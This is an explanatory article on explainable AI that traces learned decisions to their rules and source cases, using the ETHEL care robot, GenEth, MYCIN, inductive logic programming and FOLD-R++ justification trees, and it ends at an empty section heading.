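# Explaining a learned AI decision by its rules and its source cases

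## What it means to explain a decision by a rule and its cases

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn how to act from examples, so nobody wrote down the instructions they follow. One way to explain such a system's decision is to identify the learned rule that led to it and the past examples from which the system learned that rule. This approach belongs to explainable AI, a field that also studies other kinds of explanation, such as scoring how much each piece of input contributed to a decision.

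The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL that helps the staff of an assisted living facility in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and puts it off, and ETHEL accepts the delay. By the time ETHEL reminds him again, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder, and ETHEL finds a nurse and tells her that he has not agreed to take it.

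Suppose the nurse asks why the robot came to her. Part of the answer is the condition that applied, which is to alert someone if doing so would prevent more harm than keeping quiet. The rest is the past judgment behind that condition, such as a judgment in an earlier dilemma that preventing harm mattered more than respecting a patient's refusal of medicine. Anderson and Anderson, who had set out the idea in 2013, use the learned conditions to explain why the robot preferred one action to the others. They also draw on the past cases, writing that "these cases and their origin can provide support for a selected action."

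ETHEL exists only in the scenario, but the method behind it has run on real machines. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) reports a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a fuller eldercare system that adds a step before notifying the nurse. When a patient has just refused medicine, warning the patient and notifying an overseer rate equally on preventing harm and on doing good. Notifying rates worse on respect for the patient's autonomy, so the robot warns first. It notifies the overseer only if the patient doesn't respond positively to the warning.

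### The basic terms

A *case* is one recorded situation, with its features and the decision or label somebody gave it. Every training example counts as a case. For a bank, a case might be a past borrower's income and debts, plus whether the borrower repaid. For the care robot, a case is a comparison of two possible actions. It records how far each one satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm, and which action ethicists preferred.

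A *rule* is an if-then statement that gives a decision when a situation meets certain conditions. Learned rules often contain several sets of conditions, called *clauses*, any one of which is enough for the decision. The medication rule that Anderson and Anderson obtained with GenEth, their program for learning such rules from ethicists' judgments, has one clause about preventing harm and another about a large benefit to the patient. The nurse in the story needs to hear about the harm clause, since the benefit clause did not apply to her resident.

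A clause *covers* a case if the case meets the clause's conditions. A *source case* is one that helped produce the rule. Covered cases and source cases are easy to confuse, because a search for cases that match a clause will usually find its source cases. But as Liao and colleagues point out, a clause can also cover cases that played no part in training, so the search may also return cases that are not source cases.

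The *trace* of a decision is the sequence of rules and facts the system actually used to reach it. For ETHEL, the trace might start with the overdue medicine and the ignored reminder, continue to the expected harm and the harm clause, and end with the walk to the nurse. *Provenance* is the record of which facts, rules and cases a result derives from. It can go further back than the trace, to include the ethicists' original cases and, if someone recorded it, who judged them.

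*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the decision. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define it as the similarity between the logic in the explanation and the logic of the learned model. If ETHEL had rolled over to the nurse's desk only because the charger stood beside it, "to prevent harm" would be a sensible but unfaithful explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that infinitely many explanations fit any given decision, but only one matches the process that led to it. The person who receives an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is faithful.

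### Three different questions

Someone who asks "Why did the robot do that?" may want to know what produced the decision, where the rule came from, or whether the decision was right. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the other two.

Sheh and Monteath distinguish what produced a decision from where the rule behind it came from. Their example is a service robot that takes the long way around a building. Describing how the robot used its current map and sensor readings would explain the route in terms of the model it already has. The answer "Because Fred told me to go that way last week" explains how the model came to be as it is. The distinction matters most when the system has made a mistake. If a military system classifies a turtle as a weapon, highlighting part of the image can show which pixels influenced the classification. Knowing what in the training data led to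 the error may also suggest where the system will repeat it and how to fix it.

*Justification* concerns whether the decision was right. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. Their running example is a credit model. Suppose it rates an applicant's risk of default at 0.8, above the lender's limit. The rating consists of a starting value of 0.4, plus 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, minus 0.1 for a stable job. These figures explain the refusal quite precisely, but they give the applicant no reason to agree that a low income should count this much, or at all.

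A justification need not be faithful. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that someone can argue that a decision is correct without knowing anything about how the system made it. The law does little to distinguish explanation from justification. According to Tajouri and colleagues, neither the European Union's data protection regulation nor its AI Act defines "explanation", and neither explicitly requires a justification. Researchers also use the terms differently. Anderson and Anderson describe past cases as justifying a robot's action "by analogy", which assumes that a new decision is good if it resembles a good one.

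The care robot shows how the answers can differ. Its trace might be complete and its source cases all on file, but the alert could still be a mistake because the sensors registered a refusal when the resident had not heard. Liao and colleagues treat unreliable perception as a problem for such systems, and give the example of a robot whose inputs show its battery as both low and fully charged. A trace built on a false input is still a faithful account of the decision. The alert might also turn out to be right by luck, because the resident was having a stroke that appeared nowhere in the robot's data.

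### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Programs could print their own traces as early as the 1970s. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs by applying if-then rules its builders had written with the help of specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks a doctor whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, Rule 037. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the rule one level higher, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command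 HOW shows where a fact came from. The finding about oxygen came from another rule, while for the gram stain the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. MYCIN could do this because during each session it built a "history tree" of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded.

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, found that these answers stopped too early. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling over a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The wording was clear, but the reason for the rule was not. Clancey (1982), *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, which appeared as a journal article the following year, filled in the missing steps. The drug accumulates in growing bones, this discolors the teeth, and discolored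 teeth are an undesirable change in the body. MYCIN contained none of these steps, so it could print the rule but not justify it. The gap became hard to ignore when Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules with a tutoring program, GUIDON. Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical reason. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the article, MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because of the order in which people had entered the rules. Even physicians who believed and followed a rule were often unable to explain why it was correct.

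In first-generation systems, programmers supplied rules and inputs and got results. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) describes how machine learning reversed this, so that people now supply inputs and results and get rules. A learned rule has no author who can be asked to explain it, and any support for it lies in the data. This improves on MYCIN in one respect, because a computer can store cases and link them to the rules they helped produce, whereas a physician's half-remembered training is hard to record. But the cases may leave out the same information the rule does. A learning program given thousands of prescriptions, none of them for tetracycline to a child under eight, could arrive at Clancey's rule even if none of the records mentioned teeth. The care robot's cases contain somewhat more information, because each one lists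 the duties at stake.

Clancey's earlier work treated the reasons for a rule as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993, Clancey preferred to see them as a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version of the model in use, and suggested that a library of cases could ground such records.

### Readable rules and neural networks

How much of the two-part answer a system can give depends on the kind of model it learned. Some learning methods produce rules that a person can read, or decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a decision. Sheh and Monteath consider these methods able to provide even the most demanding explanations, which draw on the actual decision process and extend back to the training data. To provide them, though, developers must either keep the necessary information about training as the model learns or reconstruct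 it later.

A system with readable rules may still be unable to explain its decisions. The eldercare robot's learned rule consisted of explicit clauses derived from known cases, yet Liao and colleagues report that the version they started from could not explain its actions, because the knowledge involved was still informal and partly implicit. That knowledge was also spread over more than one component. Before the rule can compare actions, a decision tree converts the robot's perceptions into ratings of how far each action satisfies each duty. The tree is derived from a second set of source cases, which the project's ethicist provided. An explanation that cited only the clause that decided the action would omit both the tree and those cases.

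A neural network's decision is harder to explain by rules and cases, because the network contains no written rules and does not store its cases separately. It computes its output through many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, known as weights. Each case shifts many weights slightly, and later cases shift the same weights again, so what the network retains of any single case is spread across the weights and mixed with what it retains of the others. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues conclude that with millions of weights, tracing the internal process is practically impossible. Sheh and Monteath grant that a printout of every weight and intermediate value is, in a sense, an explanation taken from the decision process itself, but add that nobody could understand it for any but the most trivial problems.

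Researchers who want a rule and its cases from a network therefore have to construct both afterward. They can get a rule by fitting a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. They can find cases by estimating how much individual training examples affected an output, or by searching for past examples that the network treats as similar. A printed trace like MYCIN's is faithful because of how the system works, but researchers have to test these reconstructions for faithfulness, and even a convincing one can fail. Clancey describes a parallel in medicine, where students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" the glucose. Biological research has discredited that explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the rule.

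Whether an unfaithful explanation is acceptable depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath suggest that someone who is merely surprised by a service robot may be better served by an explanation that is easy to understand and fits the robot's behavior than by the true one. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they hold that people need the true reason and advise extreme caution with any technique that cannot readily supply it.

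## Learning a rule from cases and keeping the link

The care robot's medication rule came from *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules. A developer gives the program positive cases, in which the conclusion holds, and negative cases, in which it does not. The developer also supplies background knowledge, meaning facts and rules that the program treats as true. The program then looks for a set of clauses that is *complete*, meaning that together they cover every positive case, and *consistent*, meaning that they cover no negative case.

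*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives a toy example with four people. Alice builds Lego for a living and enjoys it. Bob also builds Lego for a living but doesn't enjoy it. Claire is an estate agent who enjoys Lego, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't. Only Alice is happy. From these cases, an ILP program could learn that people are happy if they build Lego for a living and enjoy it.

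The rule covers only Alice, but it also depends on Bob and Claire. Bob is the reason it includes enjoyment, since without him the job would be enough, and Claire is the reason it includes the job. Dave makes no difference, because he fails both conditions and the program could have reached the same rule without him. So even with four cases, the question of which cases the rule came from has more than one reasonable answer.

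ILP can learn from very few examples, sometimes from one, which suits ethics because cases on which experts agree are scarce. Anderson and Anderson (2014) chose it for *GenEth* partly for this reason and partly because they wanted clauses that could explain a choice. They compared it with a decision tree learned from the same cases, about when a car should take control from its driver. The tree's rule covered fewer new cases and was harder to read.

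### Starting from one case or from everything

Aleph, a popular ILP program modelled on the earlier Progol, builds each clause from a single positive case, the seed. It first writes the most specific clause that fits the seed, called the *bottom clause*. Suppose the seed is a red square, and the background knowledge includes the facts that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause then requires an object to be red, a square, a rectangle and a polygon. It leaves out properties the seed lacks, such as blue and triangular, even if another object has them.

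Aleph next searches for a shorter clause that uses only conditions from this list. It starts with no conditions, so the clause covers every case, and adds conditions step by step. By default, it scores each candidate clause as the number of positive cases covered minus the number of negative cases covered. It keeps the best clause, sets aside the positive cases that clause covers, and picks a new seed from the rest.

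The manual for *aleph*, a version of Aleph for the widely used SWI-Prolog system, shows a run on ten trains, five of them eastbound. The candidate rule "has a short car" covers all ten trains. Adding the condition that the short car is closed leaves only the five eastbound trains, so Aleph keeps the rule with both conditions.

This method gives every clause a parent that a developer can log and later cite, but the choice of parent may be due to chance. Any of the five eastbound trains could have been the seed for the same clause, and once Aleph has the clause, it doesn't use the other four as seeds. According to the manual, the rules can depend on the order of the positive cases. Another command avoids this by building a clause from every positive case, but it runs more slowly and usually produces clauses that overlap a great deal. An explanation that cited only the parent would also leave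 out the westbound trains, whose short open cars are the reason the clause requires a closed one.

GenEth works without a seed. It starts with a rule that covers every case and tightens it until it covers no negative cases. If the rule then misses any positive cases, GenEth adds another clause, again starting from the loosest possible conditions, and tightens it until it excludes every negative case but still covers at least one of the remaining positive cases. It repeats this until the clauses cover every positive case. Aleph also searches from general to specific, but only within the limits of the seed's bottom clause.

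### The medication dilemma in numbers

GenEth rates each action on each duty. In the simplest scale, +1 means the action satisfies the duty, −1 means it violates the duty, and 0 means the duty is not involved. For each case, GenEth subtracts the worse action's ratings from the better action's. A difference of 2 on harm means the better action does much more to prevent harm, and a negative difference on a duty means the better action does worse on that duty. GenEth creates its negative cases by swapping the two actions, which reverses the sign of every difference.

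The rule, which Anderson and Anderson call a principle, consists of clauses that set lower bounds on these differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause. A clause has the form Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and so on, where Δd is the difference for a duty and v is its bound.

The medication dilemma is the choice ETHEL faced, whether or not to notify an overseer. GenEth knew of no duties at the start. They came from an ethicist's answers as the ethicist entered four cases:

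- In the *harm case*, the patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. The ethicist's verdict was to notify, and GenEth inferred a duty to minimize harm.
- In the *small-benefit case*, the medicine would only make the patient somewhat more comfortable, and he does not want it. Here the ethicist preferred not to notify. Since benefit counts in favor of notifying, GenEth prompted for something that counted against it, and the ethicist supplied respect for the patient's autonomy.
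- In the *large-benefit case*, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the verdict was to notify. On the existing scale this case had the same numbers as the small-benefit case but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolved the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2.
- In the *no-response case*, the benefit is small again, but the patient does not answer one way or the other. The ethicist's verdict was to notify, which contradicted the small-benefit case. This time the ethicist added a new duty, to maximize interaction.

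Of the differences below, those for the no-response case are the published numbers. The others are calculated from the ethicist's ratings, with 0 for any duty that a case's description does not mention.

| Case | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Small-benefit | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Large-benefit | Notify | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
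| No-response | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

From these four cases and their reversals, GenEth produced a principle with four clauses:

- the harm difference is at least 1;
- the interaction difference is at least 1;
- the benefit difference is at least 3;
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3, the autonomy difference at least −1 and the interaction difference at least −1.

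The no-response case, written (0, 2, −2, 2), satisfies only one clause of the principle. Its harm difference of 0 is too low for the harm clause, and its benefit difference of 2 is too low for the benefit clause. The clause with four conditions fails because −2 on autonomy is below −1. The interaction clause holds because 2 is at least 1, so an explanation of the verdict should cite that clause. With the actions swapped, the case becomes (0, −2, 2, −2), which satisfies no clause, so the principle supports notifying and does not also support the opposite.

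Bounds can change as cases are added. After the harm case alone, GenEth required a harm difference of only −1 or more. This excluded the reversed case, at −2, but admitted any pair of actions that tied on harm. After the small-benefit case was added, GenEth raised the bound in the harm clause to 1. This is why Anderson and Anderson describe the principle's verdicts on new cases as provisional.

### Three kinds of source case

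GenEth can show support for a clause by listing all the cases it covers. For the benefit clause, the list contains only the large-benefit case. But that case has a benefit difference of 4, so it would satisfy a bound of 1, 2 or 3. The bound is 3 because of the small-benefit case, which has a benefit difference of 2 when reversed. The clause has to exclude the reversed case because the ethicist had decided that a small benefit did not justify notifying anyone.

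Anderson and Anderson do not report which cases set each bound, but readers can calculate this from their algorithm and the numbers above by finding, for each clause, the reversed cases that would satisfy the clause if a bound were one step lower.

| Clause | Case it covers | Reversed cases that set its bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at least 1 | Harm | Small-benefit, large-benefit or no-response (any one is enough) |
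| Interaction at least 1 | No-response | Harm, small-benefit or large-benefit (any one is enough) |
| Benefit at least 3 | Large-benefit | Small-benefit |
| Harm at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1, interaction at least −1 | Small-benefit | Harm sets the harm bound, large-benefit the benefit bound, small-benefit the autonomy bound and no-response the interaction bound |

GenEth's display would show only the small-benefit case in support of the clause with four conditions, although all four cases shaped that clause and each is responsible for a different condition. A nurse who saw only the display could learn that the robot had once been right to leave a patient alone in a similar situation, but not why the clause stops applying when the patient fails to respond.

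"Source case" can therefore mean a case that the clause *covers*, a case that *sets a bound* in the clause, or a case whose *removal would change the rule*. Identifying the third kind requires rerunning the learner without the case, because another case may take over its role. If the training set contained two identical large-benefit cases, the benefit clause would cover both, but removing only one would not change the rule.

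With only four cases, removing any of them changes the principle, and removing the small-benefit case changes it most. The three remaining verdicts all favor notifying, so a single clause requiring harm and benefit differences of at least −1 each could replace all four clauses. The small-benefit case also shaped the principle's vocabulary. The ethicist introduced autonomy to make sense of this case, and widened the benefit scale and added interaction only because later cases contradicted it. A list of covered cases attached to the harm clause or the interaction clause would not show any of these effects.

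The driving cases in *GenEth* contain an even clearer example. In one, a driver is speeding to take a passenger to the hospital, and the ethicists' verdict is that the car should not take control. When GenEth received this case, the existing principle already covered it, so the program left the principle unchanged. Someone who tested for influence at that point would have concluded that the case did not matter. Later the program learned from a driver who was speeding for no good reason, and added a clause favoring whichever action does more to keep the car within the speed limit, unless that action is much worse at preventing harm to people. The calculation shows that this condition about harm comes from the hospital case alone. It is the only reversed case with a positive difference on speed, so without it the clause would not need the condition. GenEth's display would not list the hospital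 case in support of the speeding clause, because a different clause, about harm, covers it.

Because the principle and the cases are explicit, readers can check such links. Anderson and Anderson list which clause covers which driving case. In their list, the speeding clause covers a driver who changes lanes to avoid an object, and a clause with four mild conditions covers a driver who greatly exceeds the limit. Putting the cases' numbers into the clauses gives the reverse, so the list seems to have swapped the two. The list also gives only the collision clause for a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, although the harm clause covers that case too.

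The best source cases to show in an explanation depend on what the person wants to know. Cases the rule covers suit someone who wants to see a similar situation. Cases that set the rule's bounds are more useful to someone who thinks the robot alerted too early or too late, because they show where the threshold came from. A developer who suspects that a verdict in the training set was wrong needs to know what would change without it, and can find out by rerunning the learner with that case removed.

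### An earlier program with named parents

MedEthEx, a predecessor of GenEth, advised health care workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, rated each option on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The scales allowed 18 possible cases of this dilemma. Four of them, with their reversals, were enough to learn a principle that covered the other 14.

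MedEthEx generated each of its four clauses to cover a particular training case, much as Aleph does, so each clause can be traced to its source case. One clause comes from the case of a patient with incurable cancer who refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of the disease. The ethicist's verdict was to try again. That clause requires a harm difference of at least 1 and an autonomy difference of at least −2.

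The same kind of calculation shows that the parent explains only part of this clause. In another training case, a patient refuses a lifesaving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept his decision as fully autonomous. Reversed, that case has a harm difference of 4 and an autonomy difference of −3. It meets the harm condition, so only the autonomy condition stops the clause from covering it. If a doctor asked why the program would not press a patient whose refusal was fully autonomous, the cancer patient's case would therefore be the wrong one to cite, even though it is the parent of the clause.

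### Testing the verdicts

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on each of the other 11. Most of the disagreement was about whether to press a patient to reconsider treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had addressed.

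The result is encouraging but somewhat weaker than the headline figure suggests. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed 95 of 112 times (about 85%). Also, 60% of the questions came from the training cases. A complete and consistent principle must reproduce its training verdicts, so agreement on those questions mainly shows that other ethicists share the judgments used to train the system. The remaining 40% are a better test of whether the principle extends to new cases.

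The 88% figure also covers only the system's choices of action. The ethicists did not judge whether the clause behind each choice was a good reason for it, or whether the supporting cases were the right ones to cite, so the quality of the system's explanations remains untested. Several principles can fit the same cases, and one with different clauses would have earned the same score if it gave the same answers.

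### Disagreement and large datasets

GenEth's approach depends on cases that do not contradict each other. When two do, an ethicist has to change a verdict, add a duty or widen a scale. This helps with provenance, because a developer could record which contradiction led to each new duty or wider scale. But it takes expert attention, and few datasets have an ethicist available.

Other learners accept some errors. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) explains that Aleph's scoring can be set to let the final rules miss a few positive cases or cover a few negative ones. This avoids fitting the rules to mistakes in the data, but the cases listed for a rule may then include some that contradict it. An explanation that left these out would make the rule look better supported than it is.

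Large datasets create a separate problem. One can work out by hand what each of four cases contributed, but among thousands the effect of any one case may be too small to notice, and rerunning the learner without each case in turn takes a great deal of computing. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) raises both objections and proposes a shortcut for finding the records behind an unwanted rule. It scores each record by how strongly it makes that rule apply, relative to the other rules. People can then inspect the records with high scores, for example if they suspect tampering. This is practical, but it comes closer to measuring coverage than the effect of removal, so it could miss a record like the hospital case, which shaped a clause that does not cover it. Neural network researchers face the same computing problem and estimate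 the effect of removal with methods such as influence functions.

### What recent rule learners record

Some rule learners from 2025 and 2026 keep part of the link between rules and their sources, though they differ in which part. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) wrote articles of the Italian Criminal Code as logical rules by hand and used the ILP program ILASP to learn more rules from past judgments. They encoded about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest group. One judgment led to the rule that a person who slaps another causes damage. Whenever a learned rule applies, the system adds the marker "using_judgment" to its output. Lawyers need to know whether a rule comes from the code or from a judgment, because Italian courts can treat past judgments as suggestions but not as part of the code. The marker does not name the judgment, so a lawyer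 who wanted to read it would have to look for it separately.

The learned rules came from the researchers as well as from the judgments. For theft and robbery, ILASP chose from a list of 11 candidate rules the researchers had written. For beatings and personal injury, they tried letting the program generate its own candidates. This raised the number of candidates from 21 to nearly 94,000, and the running time from a quarter of a second to about nine minutes. For some other groups of articles, the computer would have run out of memory. When people write a short list of candidates, a full account of where a rule came from has to include that list.

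In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had language models draft rules from sets of five to ten Chinese court judgments. They accepted a rule only if it applied to more than half of the judgments in its set. The judgments a rule applies to are called its "support set," and they are its source cases in the sense of coverage. Coverage is weaker evidence of a rule's origin here than it is with GenEth, because a language model may have read the statute during training and recalled it. Fan and colleagues removed statutory citations from the judgments to make this less likely, but a recalled rule would have the same support set as one learned from the judgments.

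*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a clinical system, keeps a history of revisions instead. The paper follows one rule, learned from 3,000 training samples, from version 0 to version 9. The first version caught about 95% of the patients with the condition but correctly cleared only about 15% of those without it. The system stores the reasons for the first version and the final revision, along with excerpts from the statistics and medical knowledge it used. A doctor could learn from this record why the rule changed, which neither Aleph's parents nor GenEth's display would show. But the reasons are based on overall performance and summary statistics, so the doctor could not trace them back to individual patients.

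The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which checks legal eligibility, comes closest to citing its sources as it writes, although those sources are statutes rather than cases. A language model drafts rules from tagged passages of legislation and attaches the relevant tags to each condition. A separate program then checks that every tag leads to a real passage and stores the quotation. If the model omits or invents a tag, the program looks for the passage closest in meaning. The resulting link is a guess, since that passage may not be the one the model used. Developers who adopt this design for cases would benefit from marking which links the model supplied and which the program filled in afterward.

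Newer methods may make the effect of removing a case easier to test. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a model that, after broad initial training, produces rules for new domains without further training. As is usual in ILP, the aim is a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. To check whether a case mattered, a user could leave it out, run the model again and compare the two rules. This comparison would not show the effect of the examples from the initial training, which also influence the kind of rule the model tends to find.

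## Tracing a decision back through the rules that produced it

When a system decides by applying readable rules, its trace can be a *proof tree*. The decision is at the top, and the conditions of the rule that produced it are directly below. Each condition is established by what is below it, either a stored fact or another rule with its own conditions. Every branch ends in a stored fact. A *justification tree* is a proof tree written for people, usually in plainer wording and without repeated branches.

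Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, give a small example in which a system checks loan applications against rules that people wrote by hand. Alex has monthly debts of $2,000 and a monthly income of $5,000, and the system refuses the loan. To find out why, start with the question and work down:

1. The query is whether Alex is ineligible.
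2. One rule with that conclusion refuses any person whose ratio of debt to income is greater than 0.349999, which in practice means 0.35 or more.
3. The rule has two conditions. Alex must be a person, and Alex's ratio must be over the limit.
4. The system has a stored fact for the first condition but none for the ratio, so it needs another rule, which divides monthly debt by monthly income.
5. That rule's conditions match stored facts, and it gives a ratio of 0.40.

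The resulting tree looks like this:

- Alex is not eligible (refusal rule, limit 0.349999)
  - Alex is a person (stored fact)
  - Alex's ratio is 0.40 (ratio rule)
    - Alex is a person (stored fact)
    - Alex's monthly debt is 2,000 (stored fact)
    - Alex's monthly income is 5,000 (stored fact)

This system works in the other direction but produces the same tree. It applies its rules to the stored facts, adds whatever conclusions follow, and saves each step so that it can print the tree later.

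### Rules with exceptions

Many learned rules hold only as long as no exception applies. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) presents a program that learns such *default rules*. In the paper's introductory example, two birds, Tweety and Et, can fly, while Kitty, a cat, and Polly, a penguin, cannot. The program first picks the condition that best separates the fliers from the rest, which is being a bird. This condition wrongly covers Polly, so the program swaps the positive and negative cases and learns a rule for the mistakes, which is that penguins are abnormal. The final rule is that a bird can fly unless it is abnormal. The program can repeat the swap to learn exceptions to exceptions.

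Wang and Gupta also ran FOLD-R++ on the Adult Census Income dataset, a standard test with 32,561 records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. FOLD-R++ produced 13 rules with an accuracy of 86%, while RIPPER, an older rule learner, produced 53 rules with an accuracy of 61%. The small number of rules depends on a setting that lets FOLD-R++ start learning exceptions to a rule while the rule still covers up to one wrong case for every two right ones. Without this setting, the program would generate hundreds of rules.

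Five of the 13 rules conclude that a person earns $50,000 or less, and the other eight define exceptions. Rule 1 predicts a low income for anyone not recorded as married to a civilian spouse, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The *capital-gains exception* applies to people with capital gains above $6,849. It has three exceptions of its own, one of which is for people aged 20 or younger.
- The *capital-losses exception* applies to people aged 27 or younger with an education level above 12 and capital losses between $1,974 and $2,258.

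An unmarried 19-year-old with $10,000 in capital gains would therefore meet the main condition of the capital-gains exception, but the age limit cancels that exception, so the prediction is still a low income.

To print justification trees, Wang and Gupta pass the rules to s(CASP), a reasoning program that Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) describe in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*. It starts from a query and works backward, as in the loan example. For the income of person 30, it finds that rule 1 applies:

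| Condition of rule 1 | Person 30's record | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Not married to a civilian spouse | No such marriage on record | Yes |
| Capital-gains exception does not apply | Capital gains of 0, so not above 6,849 | Yes |
| Capital-losses exception does not apply | Age 18 is within the limit of 27, but education level 7 is not above 12 | Yes |

A full explanation needs all three rows. "Because you are not married" is true of person 30 but explains the decision poorly. For an unmarried 40-year-old who works full time and has capital gains of $20,000, the capital-gains exception blocks rule 1, no other rule applies, and the program predicts a high income.

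A rule set normally contains only ways to prove things, so s(CASP) needs extra rules to show that an exception did not apply. From each rule, it generates *dual rules* that list the ways the rule can fail. An exception with conditions A, B and C fails if A is false, if A is true but B is false, or if A and B are true but C is false. This is why the printed tree for person 30 mentions an age of 18 for the capital-losses exception, even though the age condition held and the education condition failed.

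The printed tree has two weaknesses. It gives person 30's values but not the thresholds they were compared with, so a reader learns that capital gains were 0 but not that the limit was $6,849. It also begins with "there is no evidence that" the person has a civilian spouse. In this kind of logic, "not" means that the program could not prove something. The line would therefore be the same whether the field was blank or the person was recorded as single, and someone checking the decision would want to know which.

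### Answering "why not?"

Dual rules can explain why a system did *not* do something, which people often ask. In an example that Arias and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a program recommends an intraocular lens to a short-sighted patient called Peter. Its rule for laser surgery requires a patient to be short-sighted, not short of money and without a corrective lens. The program's explanation for ruling out surgery is that Peter is short of money, which it derives from the facts that he is a student and does not have rich parents. It could also have cited the corrective lens, but it stops at the first failed condition because one is enough for the proof.

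Sometimes a system can explain a decision only with a "why not?" answer, by showing why its rules failed. The income rules never conclude that anyone earns more than $50,000. The program predicts this when all five low-income rules fail. Suppose a person is married and has a bachelor's degree (education level 13) and no capital gains. Rule 1 fails because the person is married, rule 2 because it requires an education level of 12 or less, and the other three because they require capital gains above $5,000. These three facts fully explain the prediction. Because no clause produced it, a system that supports its decisions by listing the cases a clause covers would have no cases to list.

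Explanations built from failures can be hard to read. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, give one for a heart patient. In it, the label "absent" does not hold because the number of major vessels is 2 when it should be 0, with similar reasons for a second failure. The paper says the rules changed this patient's prediction from heart disease to no heart disease. But if "absent" does not hold, one would expect the conclusion to be that disease is present. Either the labels or the description must be reversed, and a doctor could easily make the same mistake.

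A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have to change. Seneviratne and colleagues' system compares Alex with Charlie, whose application it approved. Charlie has monthly debts of $1,000, a ratio of 0.20 and a credit score of 700, compared with Alex's 680. The trace supports a more useful answer, which is that the refusal rule would stop applying if Alex's monthly debts fell below about $1,750, because the ratio on an income of $5,000 would then be below the limit. That amount is well above Charlie's $1,000, and Alex's credit score played no part in the refusal.

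### When several clauses apply

More than one rule can lead to the same decision. Suppose a 70-year-old has a bachelor's degree, works 15 hours a week and has $10,000 in capital gains. Rule 4 of the income program predicts a low income from the age, education and capital gains. Rule 5 predicts the same from a similar list plus the short working week, but only if the record's survey weight, roughly the number of people it represents in the census survey, is above 199,136. The weight describes the survey rather than the person, so it would make little sense as a reason. If both rules apply, rule 4 is the better one to show first.

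Leaving a rule out of the explanation for a refusal can harm the applicant. Seneviratne and colleagues' system refused another applicant, Beth, because of a credit score of 605. Suppose a third applicant, Dana, has Alex's debts and income and Beth's credit score. Either her debts or her credit score would be enough for a refusal. If the lender mentions only the debts, Dana might spend a year paying them down and then be refused again. s(CASP) can justify each derivation separately, but Arias and colleagues have it generate only one where one is enough, because finding them all takes longer. That is a sensible default for checking a conclusion, but an applicant like Dana needs every reason for the refusal.

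### The algebra of provenance

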